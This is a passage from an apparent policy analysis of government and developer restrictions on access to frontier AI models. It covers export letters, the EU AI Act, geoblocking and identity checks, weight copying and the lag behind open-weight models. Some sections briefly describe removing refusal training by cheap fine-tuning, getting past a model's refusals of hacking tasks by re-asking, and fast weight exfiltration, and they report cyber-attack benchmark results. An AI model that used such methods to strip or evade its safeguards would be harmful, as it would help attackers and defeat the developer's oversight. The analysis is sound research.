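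Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows that courts will sometimes examine the basis for a national security claim. In February and March 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government was expected to fight the ruling.

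That case involved different laws, so we can't infer from it how a challenge to the June order would have ended, but it does give some idea of how long one could take. Anthropic sued in March and got this ruling more than five months later, in late August. The June restriction lasted only eighteen days. A judge can suspend a measure sooner with a preliminary injunction, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion planned to ask for one, but Legion took eleven days to file its complaint. A government can therefore impose a short restriction on doubtful authority and lift it before any court decides whether it was lawful.

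### The voluntary review created on 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued ten days before the letter, took a much gentler approach. It invites developers to show the government certain models before release, for a review of up to thirty days that focuses on cyber capabilities and other national security risks. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the order also calls for benchmarks to decide which "covered frontier models" to review, and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, so developers can decline a review without breaking any rule.

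The government had not published the procedures, standards or definitions for these reviews when the Mondaq article appeared, after the June controls had ended. Developers were already affected, though. On 26 June a developer that Mayer Brown doesn't name, evidently OpenAI, said that at the government's request it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. The Mondaq article, citing press reports, identifies the model as GPT-5.6. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

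The government obtained this restriction on access without imposing a licence requirement. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since developers have their own reasons to release models cautiously. But it had just seen its main competitor lose two models in an evening, and the Mondaq article describes the voluntary framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. That makes the voluntary route quick and flexible, but nobody outside the discussions can tell what evidence the government had, and a customer left off the partner list has no order to challenge.

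Nearly a month after the episode ended, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still lacked a trusted, standard process for evaluating frontier models, or proportionate remedies when it found a problem. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the process. Earlier in June, Anthropic's Amodei had argued that government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which the June letter did not provide.

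### The free-speech objection

A licence requirement for model weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The government treated posting such code online as an export and required a licence, so he sued in 1995.

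In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The judges reasoned that source code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence was therefore a prior restraint, which means that people had to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards. Among other things, officials must decide quickly and the speaker must be able to get a prompt court ruling. The encryption rules had neither a firm deadline nor meaningful judicial review. Those rules were an earlier version of the Export Administration Regulations that Lutnick cited in 2026.

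*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The court withdrew its first opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened the encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does when run.

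The usual reply is that weights aren't like source code. A cryptographer can learn something from a page of source code, but hardly anyone can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The *Bernstein* panel itself stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not make all software expressive. Even if weights do count as speech, the government can still argue that it is regulating what the file does, as it might regulate a machine, rather than what the file expresses. Supporters of the objection can answer that researchers study, modify and share weights to communicate findings, even though they need software to interpret the weights. The usual reply seems stronger for a file used mainly to run a product, and weaker for weights published as part of research.

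Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible even for people who find the speech argument unconvincing, because the protections address faults in the June letter, such as its lack of a deadline. They would also make the system more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

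An earlier American rule largely avoided the problem. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule did not control weights that a developer had already published, or closed models less powerful than the best published one. This reduced the conflict with free speech, but oddly, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory, while the control stopped applying if it published them online. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

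The objection is different for hosted models, because the user receives text but not the weights. Legion argued that Fable's answers were the kind of informational materials that sanctions law exempts. Foreigners abroad would struggle to make a constitutional claim, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Developers and people inside the United States would be better placed to bring one.

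### The European Union's power to keep a model out

The powers discussed so far belong to the state where the developer is based. The European Union, which hosts far fewer frontier developers, has a receiver-side power under its AI Act. Article 93 lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from the provider of a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the provider's basic duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
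- measures to reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restricting the model's availability on the EU market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Systemic risk roughly means a danger from the most capable models that is serious enough to affect the whole EU market or spread widely through society. Somewhat surprisingly, Article 93 requires a finding of serious concern for risk mitigation measures but doesn't repeat that requirement for withdrawing a model, which is the harshest step. The Commission would still have to justify a withdrawal as necessary and appropriate, and it would probably want an evaluation to support it.

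Article 92 governs the evaluation. The Commission's AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require access to the model through its interface or source code. An evaluation may begin after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's commitments in June came out of a similar negotiation, but Article 93 would have defined in advance the purpose of the commitments and the effect of accepting them.

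A provider that ignores a European Commission request to restrict access to a model risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can comment before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, so it could not have used Article 93 during the June episode. It is unclear whether the Commission has made a request under the article since then. Like any receiver-side restriction, Article 93 would do little against attackers who use the model from outside the EU.

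### What developers can do without a government

Developers can restrict access under their own contracts, and routinely do. Terms for hosted models typically list the countries the provider serves, forbid certain uses, and let the provider suspend accounts that break the rules. A provider can also decline to offer a model to most customers, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to selected partners. It doesn't need a finding of risk to do this, and the restriction takes effect as soon as its engineers change the settings.

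Customers have little protection against this power, partly because the provider writes the terms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the two models in June and had no contractual remedy. Legion did claim a contractual right, but it made that claim against the US government, to show that the order had harmed it. A contractual right to use a service may give a customer little protection against a provider whose government has forbidden it to supply the service.

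A developer can also change its terms to prepare for a restriction. According to the law-firm article on Mondaq, Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the June episode to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. However, a developer has more freedom to exclude customers by location than by nationality. If a company refused a customer in Boston just because he was French, and no government order required it to, he might have a discrimination claim.

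The routes differ most in how quickly they work and in who can check the decision:

| Route | Speed | Evidence needed first | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Hours | BIS's own finding of unacceptable risk, which it need not publish | Reconsideration inside the department; courts on narrow grounds |
| Published US export rule | Usually months or longer | A public explanation and defined technical limits | Public comment, sometimes only after the rule takes effect; courts on narrow grounds |
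| Voluntary review under the June order | Up to thirty days before release | Test results, with no published standard | No formal appeal, but the developer may refuse |
| Article 93 request | Probably weeks or months | A case that the measure is necessary, usually based on an evaluation | Comments from the provider; EU courts |
| Developer's own terms | Minutes or hours | None, beyond what the contract requires | Contract and discrimination claims |

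Only a BIS letter and the developer's own terms can restrict access on the day of an incident, and both require less public evidence than the other routes. A developer may hesitate to switch off a product that earns it money, especially if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. BIS loses no revenue, so it has less reason to hesitate when the evidence is weak.

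## Drawing the line by place, nationality or ownership

Once a government or developer decides on a regional restriction, the provider of a hosted model has to work out which requests to refuse. It can go by the user's location, the user's citizenship, or where the user's employer is based and who owns it. Each test needs different evidence. The provider sees a network address with every request, but it has to ask for a passport, and it may have to search company records in several countries to find out who owns an employer.

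Anthropic's ordinary terms are a well-documented example of such tests, although no particular incident prompted them and they have no exit condition. The company's published list of supported countries leaves out China and Russia. Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, explains in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) that the terms exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and those companies' employees in other countries. They also exclude companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake.

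### Where the user is

Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. Providers locate customers mostly by IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Commercial databases match these numbers to countries, and often to provinces or cities, and a lookup takes a fraction of a second. Geoblocking means refusing service based on where a connection appears to come from.

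A provider gets other clues when someone opens an account or pays. UA.News' *Майже 90% російських користувачів втратили доступ до Claude* notes that registering for Claude requires a phone number from a supported country, and Anthropic tells customers that their billing address must match their payment method's country. But these clues can be wrong about where someone is, because a student who leaves Toronto for a year in Moscow can keep her Canadian phone number and bank card.

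An IP address shows where a connection comes from, which may not be where the user is. Some companies send all their staff's traffic through one head office, and a virtual private network (VPN) makes a connection appear to come from the VPN's own server. The databases that match IP addresses to places also go out of date as networks reassign addresses, and they are generally less reliable for provinces and cities than for whole countries. Geoblocking therefore refuses some people in permitted places and admits some people outside them.

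### The Ukrainian provinces

Late in 2026, people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian-held city near the front line, found they could no longer open Claude. The Ukrainian outlet Mezha tested the service there over Vodafone's mobile network and a local provider, Dianet, and both times got a notice that it was unavailable, according to Racurs' *ШІ Claude заблокували у Запоріжжі та інших прифронтових регіонах*. Claude opened with a VPN on. A user in Kherson, which Ukraine also holds, reported being unable to activate a paid subscription. Several Ukrainian outlets carried the story, but they repeated Mezha's findings, so the public evidence is one outlet's test in one city plus complaints on social media.

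The cause is almost certainly Anthropic's list of supported regions. *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа к нейросети Claude*, an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, quotes the list as including Ukraine except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Kherson, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia regions. As izvestia.kiev.ua points out, this excludes towns that Ukraine controls as well as occupied territory. The site adds that the rule excludes companies registered or headquartered in the five regions, even when their staff work elsewhere. A firm that moved its staff from Kherson to Lviv without changing its registered address would lose access.

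The exclusion probably began at least six months before the mid-November policy update to which Ukrainian reports date it. Meduza compared the version of the list dated 12 May 2026 with the November version on Anthropic's site and found them identical. Life.ru had also quoted the exclusion on 10 November, two days before the updated policy took effect. People in the provinces went on using Claude during those months, so the November change was more likely in enforcement, perhaps through a stricter block or a new address database. Anthropic had not explained the block when OBOZ.UA's *Anthropic заблокувала Claude на окупованих і прифронтових територіях України* covered it, and izvestia.kiev.ua was still reporting it on 4 December.

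Sanctions are probably the reason for the exclusion, though they may not require one this wide. According to izvestia.kiev.ua, Western technology companies often apply sanctions along provincial borders, and Zoom and the games company Electronic Arts had earlier restricted Zaporizhzhia and Kherson this way. Artem Chystiakov, a Ukrainian software developer, has argued that US sanctions cover Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk people's republics, but not other Ukrainian regions. He was complaining about Uniswap Labs, an American cryptocurrency company. Its website had blocked the whole of Ukraine for over eight months, according to Blockworks' *Uniswap Labs front-end remains blocked in Ukraine, frustrating builders*. Compared with that block, Anthropic's provincial line is fairly precise.

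A policy could easily draw a finer line, but enforcing it would be hard. *Restricted Territories* (2025), from the translation company DeepL, names Zaporizhzhia and Kherson "or any other occupied regions of Ukraine", which suggests that the restriction depends on occupation. But blocking tools tend to follow administrative borders. Blockworks found that Cloudflare, which filters web traffic for other companies, lets customers on its paid plans block Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk by their regional codes. A regional code can't track a moving front line that cuts through a province. Anthropic could instead allow particular networks that serve Ukrainian-held towns, but someone would have to keep that list accurate during a war.

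For safety, the VPN result matters more than the map. If a VPN was enough to get in, the block mainly excluded people who obeyed it or didn't know how to get round it. Someone who plans to misuse a model has more reason to try than a teacher who wants help with a worksheet.

### Citizenship and identity checks

Changing an internet connection doesn't change a user's citizenship, so a nationality rule is harder to evade that way, but the provider has to see a document. Typically the user photographs a passport or identity card and takes a selfie, and software compares the two. An automated check can take minutes, but a disputed one can take much longer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes a Claude user who passed a check on 31 October, then faced a second review on 12 November and lost the account.

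Even a genuine passport may not establish whether a restriction applies to its holder. The June order exempted permanent residents of the United States, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is one. A dual citizen can also choose which passport to present.

A nationality rule also requires far more checks than a rule about place. To enforce a rule about place, the provider can limit document checks to accounts whose connections look suspicious. Under a rule that excludes foreigners, the provider can't tell an American in Ohio from her French neighbour without checking their documents. It therefore has to check everyone, and most of the loss of privacy falls on citizens whom the rule was not meant to restrict.

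Anthropic had started checking some users' identities in April 2026, but it could not check everyone in June. EconoTimes reports that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check, and that Anthropic may ask for a government document and a selfie. dev.ua also lists suspicious activity and features that need extra trust as possible triggers. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) reports that on 8 June the company published a new privacy policy, effective a month later, with a category called "Verification Data" for its consumer plans. If this is the change that the law-firm article on Mondaq placed during the June episode, Anthropic published it four days before the order, so it was not a response to the order.

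Officially, nobody is excluded from Claude because of their passport alone. *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), published by the small Russian technology site The Geek, explains that a Russian citizen may use Claude if they live in a supported country and work for an independent local company. But Life.ru reported that some Russians living permanently abroad lost access almost immediately after showing a Russian passport. Some users with Chinese passports described closures like those in the EconoTimes account, while others kept using Claude after the check.

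These stories come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had other evidence about their accounts, such as an earlier connection from Moscow. But if a reviewer treats a Russian passport as a sign that the user is probably in Russia, a rule about place becomes a rule about nationality without anyone deciding that it should.

UA.News relays a much larger estimate from Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI. He said that about 90 per cent of active Russian accounts had been blocked or given an extra check after the November changes, and that fewer than 5 per cent of users who sent documents had passed. His figures, which Anthropic has not confirmed, draw on market contacts, social media posts and a survey of paying subscribers. Even if he is right, many of these users were presumably in Russia, where the terms exclude them anyway, so the low pass rate doesn't show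 that the check works badly. A fair test would count how many people in permitted places fail. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

People who do have to verify their identity give up considerable privacy. They hand over a passport and a picture of their face, in some cases through Persona, an outside verification company. If those records leak, people can't change their faces as they would a password. A verified account may also link a legal name to everything its owner has asked the model, perhaps including questions about her health, debts or politics. An exile who writes about the government that issued her passport has particular reason to worry about who might obtain those records. A provider could reduce the danger by having the verification company return only a yes or no and then delete the documents, but it would then have less evidence to consult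 when someone disputed a refusal.

### Who owns the company

Before September 2025, a Chinese company could get round Anthropic's location rule by using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets out Anthropic's response, which excludes organisations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes the policy as the first of its kind from a major American AI developer.

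Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can require a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad may find it hard to resist, whatever its staff would prefer. This explains why the rule ignores citizenship. A Singaporean accountant loses access to Claude if her employer is Chinese-owned, while Chinese citizens who work for Singaporean-owned firms keep it. Anthropic also worried that Chinese-owned companies would use Claude's answers to train rival models.

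Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping rivals away from its models, and it mentioned competition when it explained the rule. But an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Calculating indirect ownership by multiplying shares can understate a company's control. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a Singapore software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36 per cent of the software firm ($0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$), which is under half. Yet the Chinese company controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the firm's other shareholders. Anthropic's broader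 wording on control would probably cover this arrangement even if the 50 per cent test did not.

The rule is less clear for a Chinese founder who lives in Singapore and owns her company outright. The 2025 announcement refers to ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, and she is an individual. But Meduza's summary of the current terms also mentions people from those regions. She may use Claude if "from" refers to where she lives, but if it refers to her birthplace or passport, the ownership test becomes another nationality test.

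The evidence for where a customer is based and who owns it comes from corporate records. Where a company register is public and online, a provider can find a registered address in minutes. Tracing the owners may take days or weeks if the chain runs through places that keep ownership private, and ownership can change whenever someone sells shares. The easiest solution is to have customers declare their owners and to investigate only when something looks wrong. That would probably identify the subsidiary of a well-known Chinese group, but it would miss a front company that lies. The same difficulty arises under American chip rules, which apply a similar headquarters test to data-centre customers.

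An individual subscriber's employer is even less visible. If an employee of a Russian company lives in Berlin and pays for Claude herself, Anthropic sees a German internet connection and a German bank card. Her account may not show where she works.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose that a restriction excludes China and that the provider can use only one test at a time:

| User | By place | By citizenship | By company |
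|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineer at an American company in California | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| American at an American company in Shanghai | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Singaporean at a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Chinese citizen in China, using an American company's app built on the model | Refused, if the app company checks | Refused, if the app company checks | Allowed |

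Anthropic's terms restrict access by both place and company, so Anthropic serves the engineer in California and refuses the users in Shanghai and Singapore. The June order would have excluded all three, assuming the engineer was not a permanent resident and answering a prompt counts as an export. Each added test excludes more of the people a government might worry about, but also more harmless people.

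When someone uses a model through an American company's app, the provider can't see the user, only an American customer, because the app company sends requests from its own servers under its own account. Only the app company can see the user's IP address or ask for her passport. Developers deal with this by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to the end users of products built on Claude and to customers who reach it through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and OpenAI warns that "offering access" outside its listed countries can lead to suspension. Anthropic's regional rule on Russian-controlled organisations also covers cloud platforms, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026).

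These contracts depend on the intermediary's checks. The privacy change that allowed Anthropic to collect verification data did not apply to its Team and Enterprise plans or its developer platform. An individual who pays for one subscription may have to show a passport, while a company that passes on requests from thousands of strangers is covered by commercial terms. Some intermediaries never had permission. UA.News cites a Russian reseller's estimate that the grey market in foreign AI models turns over 100 to 150 million roubles a month. A provider could vet its business customers or require them to report the country of each end user, though reporting would still rely on their honesty.

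### Counting the harmless users

A block by place can cut off many harmless users for each malicious user it stops. In an invented example, a region has 10 million users of a hosted model, of whom 100 are malicious. The provider blocks the region, but 80 of the malicious users get round the block, so it stops 20. If none of the harmless users gets round it, 9,999,900 of them lose access to the model, about 500,000 for each malicious user stopped.

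Fewer evasions improve the result:

| Malicious users who get round the block | Malicious users stopped | Harmless users cut off for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | About 500,000 |
| 50 | 50 | About 200,000 |
| 20 | 80 | About 125,000 |
| 0 | 100 | About 100,000 |

Even a perfectly enforced regional block cuts off about 100,000 harmless people for each malicious one, because that is their ratio in the region. To improve on that ratio, the provider would have to restrict access based on something more closely related to misuse than where people live.

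The first row also assumes that malicious users evade and harmless users don't. In general, if there are $H$ harmless and $M$ malicious users, and shares $h$ and $m$ of them get round the block, the number of harmless users cut off for each malicious user stopped is

$$\frac{H(1-h)}{M(1-m)}.$$

If 80 per cent of each group get round the block, it cuts off about 2 million harmless users and stops 20 malicious ones, so the ratio is again about 100,000 to 1. The block does the most collateral damage when determined people evade it and ordinary people comply, which seems more likely if evasion takes effort or breaks the provider's terms.

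The block also misses malicious users who live outside the region. If there are 300 of them, it stops 20 of 400 malicious users overall, or 5 per cent. With no evasion, it would stop 25 per cent.

Reducing evasion may also harm users outside the region. Suppose the provider cuts the number of successful evaders from 80 to 20 by demanding identity documents from all 50 million of its users elsewhere, and the check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them. It stops 60 more malicious users and locks out another 500,000 harmless ones, or roughly 8,300 for each extra malicious user stopped. That ratio is much better than the original block's, but it leaves out the loss of privacy for the 50 million people who had to hand over their documents.

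## Why copied weights escape a regional restriction

Checks on location, citizenship and ownership depend on a request reaching the provider. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers never sends a request. A regional restriction therefore works only while the people it excludes have neither a copy of the weights nor a good enough substitute.

### What a host can do after an incident

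Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that a new jailbreak works on its model. The controls that Toh and Jain list for a host let it respond that day, but none of them works on a copy that somebody has already downloaded:

| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider searches its records for accounts that used the jailbreak | The prompts stay on the user's machine |
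| Slow | The provider limits how many requests an account can send | The user's own hardware sets the speed |
| Patch | The provider adds a safeguard and every customer gets it at once | The user can ignore the new version and keep the old one |
| Revoke | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Retire | The provider switches the model off | The file keeps working |

Anthropic's patch, a new classifier, ended the June episode, but anyone who had the weights could run them without the classifier. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a thief who took Fable's weights would probably have something close to Mythos.

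A developer can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which puts the safeguard in the weights. But anyone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are about forty times bigger and would cost more to retrain, though probably not enough to deter a well-funded group.

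Sometimes an attacker can get past a model's refusals by repeating the request, without retraining the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, so the testers asked again a few times.

### How long a copy takes

Woodward and Rogoyski give the size of Kimi K3, the model Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as 2.8 trillion parameters. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often round these numbers so that each takes up less space. If each one takes 4 bits, the whole file comes to

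$$2.8\times10^{12}\times 4\ \text{bits} = 1.12\times10^{13}\ \text{bits} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}.$$

The 1.4-terabyte file of weights fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit line, which is common in data centres, carries $10^{10}$ bits a second and would move the file in 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. A 1-gigabit home connection would take a little over three hours. Storing each weight at 16 bits instead of 4 would quadruple these times, to about 75 minutes on the faster line. These figures assume full line speed, and real transfers are slower.

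In June, about four and a half hours passed between the arrival of Lutnick's letter and users losing access to Fable 5. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second line could have transferred a file the size of Kimi K3 more than fourteen times.

People who receive the file can also pass it on. If everyone who has it sends it to one new person every 19 minutes, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, in just over three hours. A government that wanted the model back would have to find all of those people, many of them outside its jurisdiction.

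### How a capability crosses a border

A model's abilities can reach an excluded country in four ways. The developer can publish the weights, somebody can steal them, a rival can train its own model on the original's answers, or a rival can build an equally good model independently.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available effectively worldwide. A developer could refuse downloads from certain countries, but one user in a permitted country could repost them elsewhere. An American order also doesn't bind a Chinese developer. As Lawfare reported, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, under a licence that let any business download it and run it on its own hardware. Training a frontier model takes much longer than a day, so the release can't have been a response to the order, although the marketing, which promised access without borders, may have been.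 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that the strongest closed American models were still significantly more capable.

A regional restriction doesn't slow theft, because thieves bypass licensing. If anything, it gives a foreign intelligence service more reason to steal a model that it can no longer pay to use. The developer's own security can slow theft. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the 19-minute transfer would take about 13 days, giving staff a fair chance of noticing it. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

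Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A regional restriction slows it more than other ways of copying a model, because the rival needs continuing access to collect enough answers. If the provider refuses its requests, the rival has to use resellers or false accounts, which costs more and risks exposure. The rival still keeps the answers it collected before the restriction began.

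A distilled model also inherits the original's gaps. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails American models at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that hosted models refuse most requests for attack code, so a rival collecting their answers gets few examples to learn from. After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. It is unclear how much Moonshot relied on distillation.

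Cutting off hosted access does little to slow a rival that is developing its own models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. Its Chinese developer faced severe American chip restrictions, yet claimed that the model rivaled the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. A cut-off could even speed up such work by giving foreign customers a reason to pay for it. Chip controls target such development more directly.

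### Borrowed time

A restriction can't keep substitutes from appearing, so it can only delay access to a model's abilities. If a comparable open-weight model usually arrives $L$ months after a frontier model, and the restriction starts $t$ months after the frontier model's release, it can deny people that level of ability for about $L-t$ months. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, so its restriction could do this for nearly the full $L$ months. But it couldn't delay access to the particular help that Amazon's researchers got from Fable, because the downloadable Kimi K2.7 could already match that help in Anthropic's tests.

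Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of Epoch's resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

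The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading closed developers also don't release some of their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

AISI measured the lag for hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

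Other estimates fall in roughly the same range. The Decoder reported a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months for cyber tasks. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The same article puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind because CAISI found it comparable to Opus 4.6, but the two models were released only a little over four months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, from October, and places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

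| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their numbers don't establish that the cyber lag grew during 2026. Growth would be plausible, though, because in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

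If Epoch's October lag also applied to Mythos 5, an open-weight equivalent would appear around December 2026 or January 2027. The eighteen-day restriction covered less than a tenth of that lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A restriction helps only by keeping attackers away from the closed model during that time, and only if defenders use the time to prepare.

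The lag is also a poor guide to when open-weight models become dangerous. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser appear in its public code before most users receive the update. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A model that trails the best available may therefore be good enough for an attacker.

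Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if the model fails by chance, but much less if it gets stuck at the same point every time.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

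The best public evidence on the remaining gap comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two government bodies published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot made the model available and before the planned release of its weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them.

One of the two tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached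 it on an average of 20.

In the other test, called The Last Ones, a model has to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers gave each model a foothold in the network and a fixed limit on text. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

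A success rate of one in ten matters more when nobody can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time ($1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$), and at least one of 22 about 90 per cent of the time. A hosted provider might notice the failures and close the account, but an attacker with a downloaded copy only has to pay for the computing to keep trying, unless the target notices. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one would be, because it had no defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm.

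UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full capabilities, an advantage ordinary users don't get. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap between a public version of a closed model and a downloaded Kimi K3 may therefore be smaller than these results suggest.

The assessment was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the two bodies could run, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. But both tests indicate that in July 2026, denying someone the best closed models deprived them of some capabilities, particularly the ability to write the most serious exploits, but no longer prevented them from automating attacks on small, badly defended networks.

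### The encryption controls of the 1990s

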